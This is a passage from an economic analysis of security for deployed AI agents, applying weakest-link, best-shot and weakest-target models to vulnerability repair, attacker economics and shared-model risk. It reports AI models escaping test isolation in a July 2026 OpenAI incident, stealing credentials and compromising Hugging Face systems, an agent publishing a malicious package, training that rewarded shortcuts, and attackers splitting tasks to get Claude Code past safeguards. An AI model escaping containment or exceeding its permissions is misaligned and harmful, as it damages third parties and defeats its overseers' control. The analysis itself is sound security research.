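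VulnCheck also found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, two of which attackers are known to have exploited. It takes this low number as a sign that the danger was overstated, but the number could also be low because flaws were fixed before attackers found them.

Duplicates matter more for the best-shot model. The ledger marks about 1,650 findings as duplicates, nearly all added between September and November. VulnCheck asks how the share of valid findings could rise at the same time. This is possible because the dashboard counts a finding as valid if the flaw is real, even if someone had already reported it. When Anthropic is second to find a flaw, its finding adds nothing to anyone's safety. Garrity gives the example of a flaw in OpenSSL that another group, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Some of the duplicates may instead be repeats within Anthropic's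 own scans.

### Cheap discovery and expensive repair

In the best-shot model, the party with the lowest costs provides all the protection. In open-source software, Anthropic can find flaws cheaply, but maintainers do most of the repairs, often unpaid. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Finding more flaws will not make users safer if the maintainers are already working at full capacity.

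Repairs go faster when the finder owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its browser, Firefox, while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that companies using its scanning product, which is built on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code. They do the repair work and also get much of the benefit, whereas a volunteer maintainer does the work for millions of strangers.

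By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidates but manually reviewed only about 6,000. That month, it responded to its shortage of reviewers by letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. This removes the queue at Anthropic but shifts the checking to maintainers. If the aim is for the work to be done by whoever can do it at the lowest cost, Anthropic or the companies that depend on the software could instead pay for reviewers and repairs. Anthropic has partnered with the Open Source Security Foundation's Alpha-Omega project, which helps maintainers process reports.

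### From a patch to an installed patch

One party can supply a patch for everyone, but even a perfect patch protects only the deployers who install it. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, with a warning that this doesn't mean the fix is widely installed.

The rule for this last step depends on how the harm occurs. If attackers break into each unpatched deployment separately, total harm falls in proportion to the share that installs the fix, which is the total-effort rule. If one unpatched agent gives access to a system that many firms share, the slowest firm determines everyone's safety, which is the weakest-link rule. Even if 95% of deployers are up to date, the chance that all 20 in a random group are up to date is only 36%.

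In the October 2026 count of n8n installations, about two in three were still running versions with critical vulnerabilities. A publisher can lower such figures with automatic updates, which don't require the owner to decide. These suit a personal assistant better than a firm's ordering system, where an untested update might stop the orders. They also install a bad release for everyone at once.

### Monitoring by the developer

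In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. It detected the activity in mid-September and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers told the model they were doing legitimate security testing and split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Over about ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

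In this case, the developer had the advantage of a central view. It could see one operation directed at dozens of targets, while a targeted company might see only a few odd requests in its own logs. Closing the accounts protected all of the targets, including any that had never noticed the attack. But the protection came late for some of them. Anthropic acknowledged that a small number of the intrusions had succeeded.

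Most of this account comes from Anthropic's own investigation. Anthropic did not name the targets or publish technical traces that other security teams could have used to look for the same attackers. Outsiders therefore could not confirm who the attackers were or how many victims there were, or tell whether the group continued with another model.

The main weakness of central safeguards is that someone who wants to misuse an agent can look for a model without them. Honest deployers, by contrast, have no reason to avoid a developer's protections against prompt injection. If an attacker can use any of several models that are good enough for the attack, security depends mostly on the least protected one. The weakest-link model then applies across developers, even if protection looks like best shot among one developer's customers.

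A developer's safeguard prevents less misuse when more misusers can switch to another model. If it blocks a share e of attempts on the developer's model, and a share s of misusers can move to an unprotected model that works just as well, it prevents e(1 − s) of all attempts. A safeguard that blocks 90% of attempts on the developer's model prevents 45% of all attempts if half the misusers can switch, and 9% if nine in ten can. In the last case, even a perfect safeguard would prevent only 10%.

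Open-weight models make switching easier because anyone can download them. A user who runs one on private hardware has no account for the developer to monitor or close, and can remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months in 2026. Closed models from other companies may also become available without strong safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

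Some misusers may be unable to switch as soon as the four-month lag in general capability has passed. The gap may be longer for particular skills, such as finding software flaws, and a large model needs expensive hardware. Misusers who rent that hardware can still lose access if the hosting company monitors them. Central safeguards also remain somewhat useful against people who lack the skill or patience to set up an alternative.

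For everyone else, the main benefit of safeguards on the newest model is time to repair software. By convention, whoever finds a flaw usually gives maintainers up to 90 days before publishing it. If the four-month lag also held for finding flaws, a maintainer who needed all 90 days would leave deployers about one month to install the fix. Many repairs in Project Glasswing have taken longer than that. Nearly seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, although many of those reports were recent.

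## Attackers who choose among deployers

A deployer that has not installed a patch is harmed only if somebody attacks it. In the weakest-link model, a break-in at one deployer hurts the whole group, but many attackers need only one victim and leave everybody else alone. For example, a criminal who wants a machine for sending spam will take whichever one is easiest to break into.

### The weakest-target game

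Grossklags and colleagues call this the weakest-target game. The attacker always succeeds against the party with the lowest protection, or all parties tied for lowest, and leaves the rest unharmed. They intend it to describe spammers, low-skilled attackers who use ready-made tools, and insiders who want to do a lot of damage with little effort. Someone who hijacks agents to send messages is in much the same position if all the agents are equally useful.

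Suppose an attack is certain and costs its victim 10, and A and B each spend 2 on protection. They tie, so both lose 10. Either could escape by spending 2.01, but the other would then be the only target and would gain by spending 2.02. They keep outspending each other until escape costs about 10, as much as the attack itself. The one spending less then does better to spend nothing and accept the loss. Its rival now needs to spend only 0.01 to stay ahead, so it cuts back, and the cycle repeats. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each party settles on a definite level of protection.

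It does have an equilibrium in which the parties choose at random. With two deployers, each spends an amount drawn evenly from the range between 0 and 10. A deployer that spends z is the victim if the other spends more, which has a probability of 1 − z/10, so its expected cost is

z + 10(1 − z/10) = 10.

The cost is 10 whatever z is, so neither deployer can gain by spending more or less. A deployer would also lose 10 if it did nothing and the attacker was certain to pick it, so the competition to avoid the attack uses up everything that protection could have saved.

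In a group of N deployers, the probability that a given deployer spends at most z is 1 − (1 − z/10)^(1/(N − 1)). Each spends 10(N − 1)/N on average.

| Number of deployers | Average spending by each | Chance of being the victim | Total cost in equilibrium | Total cost with one decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

The attacker does 10 worth of damage in every row. In the group of 100, the deployers spend the other 990 shifting that damage onto one another.

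The last column shows what a planner would do, which is to leave one deployer unprotected as a decoy and give the others the smallest possible amount of protection, at almost no cost. If backups or other self-insurance could cover the decoy's loss for 5, the total would fall to 5. A real firm would want payment to serve as the decoy, but Grossklags and colleagues note that the decoy need not be a real firm. A honeypot, such as the one Censys probably found among its exposed tool servers, can attract the attacker at little cost and show defenders how the attacker works. But the attacker has to mistake it for a real target and settle for one victim.

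Self-insurance also changes what deployers do without a planner. If it costs 5, no deployer will accept an expected cost above 5, and some insure themselves and take no protection. The chance that a given deployer does this is 29% in a group of three and 0.7% in a group of 100, because deployers in a large group are more tempted to gamble that someone else will be the least protected.

Grossklags and colleagues also consider an attacker who may fail against even the weakest party if that party is well protected. Everyone then chooses full protection as long as it costs no more than self-insurance. If full protection costs 3 and self-insurance 5, ten deployers spend 30 in total and no attack succeeds. The group still overspends, because a single insured decoy would have cost 5.

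Random choice is common in games against an opponent who adapts, though it may seem an odd description of how firms set their agents' permissions. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) explains that when two sides divide limited budgets among many targets, an opponent who can predict a fixed allocation can exploit it. Grossklags and colleagues are more cautious about their own result, noting that economists doubt whether people recognise random play and respond to it correctly. The prediction that careful firms try to stay slightly ahead of careless ones is easier to believe than the exact probabilities.

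### How it differs from the weakest link

The lowest level of care determines the outcome under both rules, but the rules give deployers opposite incentives. Under the weakest-link rule, deployer A gains nothing by being more careful than deployer C, so it cuts its care to match C's. In the weakest-target game, A is safe only if it is more careful than at least one other deployer.

Care by one deployer also now harms the others, because it diverts the attacker to them. The other three deployers should welcome D, which has a high cost of care and is likely to become the target in their place, although they would have been better off excluding it from the weakest-link group. A and B would lose by teaching C how to secure its agent, whereas under the weakest-link rule they had reason to pay C to take more care.

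The difference depends on what the attacker can reach from the victim. If C's agent can access only C's mailbox, an attack on C doesn't harm A or B. If the agent also has a credential for the shared ordering system, the attacker may choose C for its weak protection and still damage the records of all three.

### Why most careless users go unharmed

Most careless people never seem to be harmed, although both models predict trouble for the least careful. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, observe that a majority of internet users appear unharmed each year, which is hard to reconcile with a weakest-link analysis. Attackers are also heavily outnumbered. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calculates that even two million attackers would face two billion users, or 1,000 each. An attacker who tries every way in can threaten some of these users, but not all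 of them.

Florêncio and Herley answer that an attacker who targets a whole population faces the sum of its defences. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

An example with agents shows why the defences add up. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 to run against 10,000 agents and earns $20 from each one that gives way, so it needs 50 successes to break even. If 1% of the agents give way, the attack earns $2,000 and is worth running. If owners take more care and the share falls to 0.4%, it earns only $800 and the attacker gives up. The 40 owners whose agents would still have given way are now safe too, free riding on the care of the other 9,960.

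This is a strong objection to using the number of exposed agents to forecast the number of victims. Carelessness is still unsafe, though, because the 40 owners escape only because the attacker can't tell them apart from the rest. If they were easy to recognise, a smaller attack on them alone might be worthwhile.

### Finding the targets that pay

Herley states the attacker's constraint as

E{G} − C > 0,

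where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its average cost. The average includes failed attacks, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. An attack that works beautifully on one victim can therefore still lose money as a business.

Some attackers try everybody instead of searching for victims. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost, as with bulk spam. Most kinds of attack require some work on each target, so the attacker has to guess which targets will be worth it.

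Suppose that 1 target in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to pay. Herley divides the second number by the first:

(1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500.

The attacker must find a sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. In a population of a million, 100 targets are good. If all 100 show the sign and so does 1 in 500 of the rest, the attacker goes after about 2,100 targets and profits from 100, or 1 in 21. Few tests discriminate that well. Herley compares this with mammograms, where a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women who have cancer as among those who don't.

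An attacker can also use a stricter test and attack fewer people, but then misses most of the good targets. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley adds that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs value to be both visible and concentrated among a few people. A deployer whose agent controls something valuable may go unnoticed because nothing about the deployer stands out.

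An attacker may earn little even from a successful break-in. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money on before the bank notices. When Herley wrote, buyers paid about $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines in developed countries. A hijacked agent may be worth more if it can make payments or read a company's mail, but the attacker still has to turn that access into money.

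Herley's argument is weakest where carelessness is visible from outside, because an internet scan can then do most of the difficult work of selecting targets. Wiz estimated that about one in ten exposed tool servers gives access to a sensitive system. If every such system were worth money to an attacker who needed 1 attack in 20 to pay, the required ratio would be (1/20) ÷ (1/10) = 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the attacker needs no further sign, because attacking exposed servers at random would pay. If only one sensitive system in ten could be turned into money, the ratio would be 5, which is still far easier to reach than 500.

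### Cheaper attacks and smaller targets

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models remove much of the protection that small and obscure targets used to enjoy. Their starting point is a simple formula for an attack's value:

value = (profit per victim) × (number of victims) − (cost of finding a flaw and building a way to use it).

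The attack breaks even when the number of victims equals the cost divided by the profit per victim. At a profit of $5 per victim, an attack that costs $50,000 to prepare needs 10,000 victims, and one that costs $500 needs 100. The next table applies these invented costs to three programs, assuming the attack reaches every user.

| Users of the program | Value if preparation costs $50,000 | Value if preparation costs $500 |
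|---|---|---|
| 200 | −$49,000 | $500 |
| 5,000 | −$25,000 | $24,500 |
| 1,000,000 | $4,950,000 | $4,999,500 |

The popular program was already worth attacking, so making attacks easier hardly changes its risk, but it greatly increases the risk to users of the other two, who had been safe because there were so few of them. Software with fewer users is usually easier to attack, but not proportionally easier, as Carlini and colleagues point out. A program with a thousandth of the users takes much more than a thousandth of the work to attack.

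Carlini and colleagues also expect profit per victim to rise. Criminals have tended to treat all their victims alike because studying each one took too much human time. A model can do some of that work, and if it raised the profit from $5 to $50, even the $50,000 attack would need only 1,000 victims to break even. Models make mistakes, but a criminal can tolerate some failures. At $5 per victim, if one attempt in ten fails, the $500 attack needs 112 attempts to break even instead of 100.

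Cheaper attacks also weaken Herley's constraint. The share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even is roughly the cost of an attack divided by the gain from a success. If the cost falls a hundredfold, that share drops from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000, and the required sign needs to be only 5 times more common among good targets than among other targets. If the cost falls a thousandfold, the attacker doesn't need a sign. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, similarly argues that a thousandfold drop would change the problem from choosing targets to making enough attempts.

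Such a large drop requires every part of the attacker's cost to fall. Suppose models cut 90% of the cost by a factor of a hundred, while the remaining 10%, such as the cost of recruiting people to move stolen money, stays the same. The total falls only to 10.9% of what it was, and the required ratio falls from 500 to about 55. The answer to Florêncio and Herley therefore depends heavily on how much of a crime models can automate, including the steps after the break-in.

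Defenders face the same arithmetic from the other side. According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack stops paying once the probability of blocking it exceeds

1 − (cost of the attack)/(gain from a success).

If a successful attack is worth $100 and each attempt costs $20, deployers can deter the attacker by blocking 80% of attempts. If an attempt costs $2, they have to block 98%. The same level of care can therefore stop deterring attackers when attempts become cheaper.

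Later work supports the direction of the argument, though not with counts of actual victims. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same argument about fixed costs and predicts that poorly maintained systems will become worth attacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the effect with risk models. In its ransomware scenarios, AI leads to many more successful attacks by groups that target small enterprises, but only modestly more by those that target large ones. These estimates partly reflect the models' assumptions about attackers.

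### What has changed since May 2025

Two judgements that Carlini and colleagues made in May 2025 are now out of date. They thought that models were not yet as capable as human experts at finding or exploiting flaws, and that models were unlikely to do much for states, which already had all the resources they needed.

Four months later, Anthropic detected the state-backed espionage campaign that used Claude Code. In 2026, Project Glasswing showed that models could find real flaws in many open-source projects, not only in a few famous programs.

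Anthropic ran short of people to check the findings, but a criminal could skip most of that work, because acting on a false finding leads only to one failed attempt. Finding flaws easily may therefore help attackers sooner than it helps the owners of small programs, who often have nobody to make the repairs.

The break-ins during Anthropic's security evaluations show that attackers may need little skill. They were rare, but Anthropic had not asked the models to look for easy victims, so the low rate is weak evidence of how often a deliberate attacker would succeed.

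This evidence doesn't settle whether small deployers have become profitable targets. The espionage group presumably chose its targets for their information, and a state may accept costs that would ruin a criminal. Project Glasswing measured flaws, but not what attackers could earn from them. Testing Carlini and colleagues' claim properly would require data on what criminals spend and earn per victim, and on whether their victims are getting smaller. The 2026 evidence makes the low costs in their formula much more plausible, but it is less informative about profits.

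### Waiting to see which link the attacker chooses

A deployer facing selective attackers might save money by waiting to see what they target. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore ask whether it can be rational to let some attacks succeed. Their links are different ways into one defender's system, whereas the links in the earlier models were different deployers. The defender can block each threat at a cost but is unsure which one the attacker will use. Over repeated rounds, attacks reveal the weak link, and the defender can then spend money on it.

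Suppose an agent has ten possible weaknesses and each costs 4 to fix. Only one is easy enough to interest an attacker, and the deployer doesn't know which. Fixing all ten in advance costs 40. If the deployer waits, it loses 10 in one attack and then pays 4 to fix the weakness the attacker used, for a total of 14.

The deployer should still fix a weakness in advance if an attacker is likely enough to use it. If that probability is q, waiting has an expected cost of 14q and fixing the weakness now costs 4, so fixing it first is better when q exceeds 4/14, or about 29%. With ten equally likely candidates, each q is 10%, so the deployer waits. If three of the ten weaknesses were attractive to attackers, though, it would suffer three attacks and spend 42 in all, slightly more than the cost of fixing all ten at the start.

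Even a well-run firm may therefore spend little on agent security because it is uncertain where attacks will come from. But this defence depends on the loss being small and on the deployer surviving it. Suppose the attacker copies private customer records, and the loss is 1,000. Waiting until after the attack to repair the weakness then costs 1,004, so a weakness is worth fixing in advance if the chance that it will be exploited is above 0.4%. All ten weaknesses exceed that threshold. Repairing the weakness after the attack keeps the next intruder out, but the first intruder still has the records.

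The calculation also changes when it includes other people's losses. If an attack costs the deployer 10 and its customers 100, waiting costs the deployer 14 but costs them all 114 in total. Fixing all ten weaknesses for 40 would be better overall, but the deployer would still prefer to wait.

Learning from an attack takes time and requires the victim to notice it. The two companies that didn't know about their break-ins until Anthropic contacted them could not have learned from them before then. Deployers can also learn from one another's losses, which makes waiting even more attractive because each would prefer that someone else be attacked first. Learning from others works only if victims publish what happened and attacks spread slowly. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published spread too quickly for most of its victims to learn from the first.

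### States, saboteurs and accidents

Attackers seeking profit stop when an attack costs more than it gains, but others may continue. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes criminals, who spread their attacks over poorly defended targets, from states preparing to cause disruption and from saboteurs, for whom cost matters little. It focuses on the technology that many firms' agents share, which is valuable to attack but also unusually well defended.

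Suppose a criminal can attack firms one at a time, gaining 10 from each at a cost of 5, or attack the system they share, gaining 10 from every firm at a total cost of 2,000, including the risk of arrest. If K firms share the system, attacking them all individually nets 5K and attacking the system nets 10K − 2,000, so the system is the better target only when K is above 400. A saboteur who cares about the damage and not the cost would choose the shared system even with 50 firms.

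*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* concludes that a history of mostly criminal attacks, which the financial system absorbed without lasting harm, is a poor guide to the worst case. Florêncio and Herley's observation that most careless users go unharmed has the same limit. It is good evidence about criminals who need a return on their effort, but much weaker evidence about what a state would do to a deployer whose agent controls something the state wants. A decoy would not distract such an attacker either if it lacked the particular records or machines the attacker wanted.

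Accidents involve no choice of target, so a decoy would be useless against them. PocketOS's agent deleted live data, and the company would have been no safer or more exposed if another firm had run its agents more carefully. Deployers who guard against accidents therefore do not push the harm onto one another, and the overspending found in the weakest-target game does not arise.

Being small or obscure does not protect a deployer from accidents, because nobody has to find the deployer or profit from the accident. When other deployers take care, a mass attack becomes less worthwhile, but a careless deployer's risk of an accident stays the same, so each careless deployer adds its own risk.

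Böhme and Moore's reasoning applies in part to accidents. A deployer can learn from a small accident, such as an agent sending the wrong file to a colleague, and tighten the agent's permissions. But an attacker looks for the weakest point and so tends to reveal it, whereas an accident happens wherever the agent was working. A deployer that fixes the cause of its first accident therefore has less reason to think it has fixed its weakest point than one that fixes the cause of its first attack.

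## Harms that follow no single rule

Some harms depend on every deployer's care, but much more on that of the least careful. Suppose A, B and C let their agents send one another instructions about orders. A forged instruction is most likely to enter through C's agent, because C takes the least care. A and B may still catch it if they check what their agents receive, so their care matters too. The weakest-link rule would count only C's care, while the total-effort rule would count all three equally.

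### A scale from the minimum to the maximum

A formula called the generalised mean covers the pure rules and the cases between them:

F = ((x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)/n)^(1/r).

The exponent r determines whose care counts most. At r = 1, F is the average, which is equivalent to total effort for a group of fixed size. F approaches the lowest level of care as r falls towards minus infinity, and the highest as r rises towards infinity.

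In this example, three deployers have care levels of 1, 4 and 16. At r = −1, F is the harmonic mean, which is 3/(1/1 + 1/4 + 1/16) = 2.3. The last three columns of the table show the rise in F when one deployer adds a unit of care.

| Exponent r | F | Extra unit from the deployer at 1 | From the deployer at 4 | From the deployer at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 2.3 | 1.41 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
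| 1 (average) | 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 (quadratic mean) | 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| ∞ (maximum) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the harmonic mean, an extra unit of care from the least careful deployer raises safety about 220 times as much as one from the most careful deployer. An insurer that could improve only one firm would therefore choose the least careful, as it would under the strict minimum. Unlike under the strict minimum, though, extra care from the other firms still adds some safety.

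Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call a good "weaker-link" if increasing the smallest contribution helps most, increasing the next smallest helps second most, and so on. One of their examples is protection against computer viruses on a network. For a "better-shot" good, the largest contribution has the largest effect, but smaller ones still help. The second polio vaccine was useful even after the first, and a second backup of the order records would be too. Arce and Sandler credit both ideas to the economist Richard Cornes, who proposed them in 1993 because counting only the smallest or largest contribution seemed too extreme for most real cases.

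Firms match one another's care under a strict minimum, but they may not under a weaker-link rule, as Arce and Sandler show with a small game. Two parties each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. In one version, each party gets a benefit of 2 if one contributes one unit and the other none, 4 if both contribute one, and 8 if both contribute two. This version has seven equilibria: three in which the parties match, and four in which one party contributes one unit more than the other.

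In a second version, a lone unit brings 3 instead of 2, and later units are worth less than before. In the only remaining equilibria, one party contributes a single unit and the other contributes nothing. The contributor ends up with 1 and the free rider with 3. Each would get 4 if both contributed two units, but either could then get 4.5 by cutting back to one. Firms can therefore free ride even when the least careful one matters most, provided that most of the benefit comes from the first precautions.

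Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analyse a version of the generalised mean in which each party has its own weight. Under their assumptions about preferences, an exponent below 1 leaves only one equilibrium with any safety, whereas an exponent above 1 typically allows several. The strict minimum is an exception and has a whole range of equilibria. To judge which of these is most plausible, they follow the single equilibrium as the exponent falls towards minus infinity. It usually ends up below the best equilibrium in the range, which counts against Varian's expectation that parties would settle on the best one, at least if real systems are only approximately weakest-link.

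### Protection that a partner can undo

The generalised mean combines everyone's levels of care, which it takes as given. A firm also has to decide whether its own protection is worth buying when harm can still reach it through a partner. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) analyse this problem in *Interdependent Security*. Their main example is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

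In this model, a firm without protection faces a probability p of a direct loss L. Protection removes this risk, but each unprotected partner can still pass harm on with probability q. The loss happens only once, so a second failure does no further damage.

Suppose that k of the firm's partners have no protection. The firm's own protection makes a difference only if a direct loss would have occurred and none of those partners would have caused the loss anyway. The most that protection is worth is therefore

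p(1 − q)ᵏL.

In a group of n firms, the limit is pL if all the partners protect themselves (k = 0) and p(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹L if none of them do (k = n − 1). The next table uses p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 100.

| Unprotected partners | Most that protection is worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 0.1 |

Now suppose protection costs 12 in a group of 11 identical firms. If all of them protect themselves, each pays 12 and avoids an expected loss of 20, so none wants to stop. If none does, each has an expected loss of about 72. A firm that protected itself alone would pay 12 and still expect to lose 65 through its partners, a total of 77, so it is better off doing nothing. The group can therefore stay at 72 each when it could have paid 12 each. Kunreuther and Heal prove that when the parties are identical, either everybody protects or nobody does in any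 equilibrium.

The discouraging effect depends on the loss happening only once. If every incident cost the firm another 100, protection would be worth 20 whatever the partners did, because stopping one incident would save 100 even if others occurred that year. A leak of customers' private data is close to a one-time loss, since a second leak of the same records adds little. But each fraudulent payment takes more money, so careless partners give a firm whose agents only make payments less reason to give up on protection.

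The limit also depends on whether one source of harm can reach many victims. The table follows Kunreuther and Heal's computer-network case, in which an infected machine can infect all the others. In their airline case, a bag can explode on only one plane, so they divide q among the partners, which raises the limit with ten unprotected partners from 7.0 to 18.1. A false instruction addressed to one firm's agent is like the bag, while a stolen credential that opens every partner's system is like the infection, because one attacker can use it without making it less useful to the next.

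### Tipping a group of firms

A firm in this example will pay 12 for protection if at most four of its partners are unprotected. If six of the 11 firms protect themselves, perhaps because a customer requires it, each of the other five has only four unprotected partners and gains by doing the same, so all 11 end up protected. If only five protect themselves, each of the other six has five unprotected partners. Protection is then worth only 11.8 to each of them, so they don't buy it.

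*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the idea to parties that differ from one another. This extension suits agents because a platform that many firms' agents connect to can do more harm than a small shop. Suppose one of the 11 firms is such a platform. Without protection, it passes harm to each partner with probability 0.45, while each of the ten ordinary firms does so with probability 0.05. Protection still costs 12.

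While the platform is unprotected, an ordinary firm would pay at most 11 for protection, even if the other nine had already bought it. Once the platform is protected, an ordinary firm would pay up to 12.6, even if none of the others had bought protection, so all ten gain by joining. The platform itself would pay at most 11.97 when nobody else is protected, so it would not buy protection, although a payment of 0.03 to the platform would be enough to secure the whole group. Real cases will rarely be so finely balanced, but *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows more generally that the smallest group able to tip the others into buying protection is also the cheapest to persuade.

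For agents, p is the chance that an attack reaches a firm through its own agent's inputs, such as an email from a stranger, and q is the chance that a partner's hijacked agent passes on a harmful instruction or a usable credential. The Vercel breach was a loss that came through a partner, since the attacker got in through a supplier that an employee had trusted with broad access. Nobody has published estimates of p and q for agents, so it is not known how many firms would have to act before the rest followed.

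A firm can also lower q for itself. When Kunreuther and Heal wrote, the Israeli airline El Al did screen bags from other airlines, and a deployer can likewise have its agent treat partners' messages as suspiciously as strangers' emails. If that halved q to 0.05, protection would be worth about 12 with ten unprotected partners, instead of 7, so the firm would have less reason to copy its partners' neglect. But agents from different firms would work together more slowly, since much of their usefulness comes from acting on one another's messages without checking.

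### When many deployers share a model

Kunreuther and Heal treat the partners' failures as independent, but an injected instruction that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, even if the agents never communicate.

Suppose 100 deployers each have a 1% chance of becoming a victim in a given year. On average, there will be about one victim a year, whether the deployers fail separately or together. In the second row of the table, half of each deployer's risk comes from its own mistakes and half from a flaw in the shared model that affects all of them at once.

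| Source of the risk | Chance of at least one victim | Chance that all 100 are victims | Average number of victims in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate failures | 63% | Practically zero | 4 |
| Half separate, half from one shared model | 40% | 0.5% | 52 |
| One shared model | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Four models with 25 deployers each | 4% | Practically zero | 26 |

A long period without incidents is weak evidence of safety for a group that relies on one model, because shared failures are rarer but larger. In the third row, the group has a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident, but the first incident will affect every member.

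The worst years matter most when help is limited. A company that restores damaged systems might cope with four victims at once but not with 52. Spreading the 100 deployers across four models cuts a typical shared incident to 25 victims, but incidents happen about four times as often. Four developers also have to find and repair flaws, whereas with a single model, one developer's repair could protect all the deployers.

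Adding deployers does not protect against failures in a shared model. If deployers fail independently, the average share of them hit in the worst 1% of years falls from 4.4% in a group of 100 to about 1.3% in a group of 10,000. If half the risk comes from a shared model, that share is about 50% in either group.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make this point about finance, where regulators usually rely on institutions getting into trouble independently of one another. Both economists work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, and the paper is preliminary. They show that a shared model keeps losses in bad years above a minimum, however many agents the system contains.

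Agents can also spread harm in two ways after it begins. The first is technical contagion, in which a compromised agent compromises the agents connected to it. If each one compromises m others on average and m is below 1, an incident that starts with one agent reaches about 1/(1 − m) agents in total, or 2 agents at m = 0.5 and 10 at m = 0.9. If m is above 1, the incident can spread through much of the network. In the earlier example, the firm has ten unprotected partners and q = 0.1, so m is exactly 1.

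The other is deference, in which agents act because other agents are acting. A trading agent that sells because others are selling is correlated with them even if it runs on a different model. Nagaraj and Lee point out that separating agents' technical connections may then fail to contain an outbreak, because a compromised agent can still persuade the others.

Their underinvestment result is closest to the economic models. Members of a group linked by contagion spend too little on prevention when each decides for itself, and the shortfall is proportional to how far an incident spreads. A calculation much cruder than their model shows why. Suppose a precaution costs a firm 3 and lowers its chance of starting an incident by one percentage point, and an incident costs each firm it reaches 100. The precaution saves the firm 1 on average, so the firm declines it. If an incident also reaches nine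 other firms, the precaution saves them 9 in total, but the firm ignores this benefit, which grows by 1 with each additional firm reached.

Nagaraj and Lee confine the shortfall to prevention because they assume that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, in which case better monitoring would do nothing to reduce the worst harms. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that makes thousands of trades a minute, but doubtful for one that must wait for a person to approve each large payment, because that review comes before the harm. They describe their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting the model to real deployment data for later work. The direction of the result is sound wherever firms ignore one another's losses, but nobody can yet say how large the shortfall is.

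### The Hugging Face incident, layer by layer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the programs that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

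OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, but other parties controlled some of the protections that could have stopped or limited the attack. The table lists eight of these protections. The last column is an interpretation, since neither OpenAI nor METR uses the economists' rules.

| Layer | Who controlled it | Its state at the time | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | The creators of the test, and OpenAI | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Total effort |
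| Model training | OpenAI | Training had sometimes rewarded shortcuts | Best shot among copies of a model |
| Safeguards used in public products | OpenAI | Switched off or reduced | Best shot |
| Isolation from the internet | OpenAI, and JFrog, which supplied a software service | Flaws left a way out | Weakest link |
| Alerts and response | OpenAI | Staff let a test run continue after an alert on 27 June | Best shot |
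| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | OpenAI | Not running on these tests | Best shot |
| Users' credentials | Users of Hugging Face and other services | Some were public | Weakest link |
| Defences of the target | Hugging Face | Contained exploitable flaws | Weakest link |

The isolation layer followed the weakest-link rule. After an outage and a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a flaw OpenAI did not know about. Closing several gaps had left the isolation about as weak as before, because the agents needed only one gap to get out.

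The same holds for the credentials. One agent found working credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Other users keeping their credentials private did not protect Hugging Face from the exposed ones.

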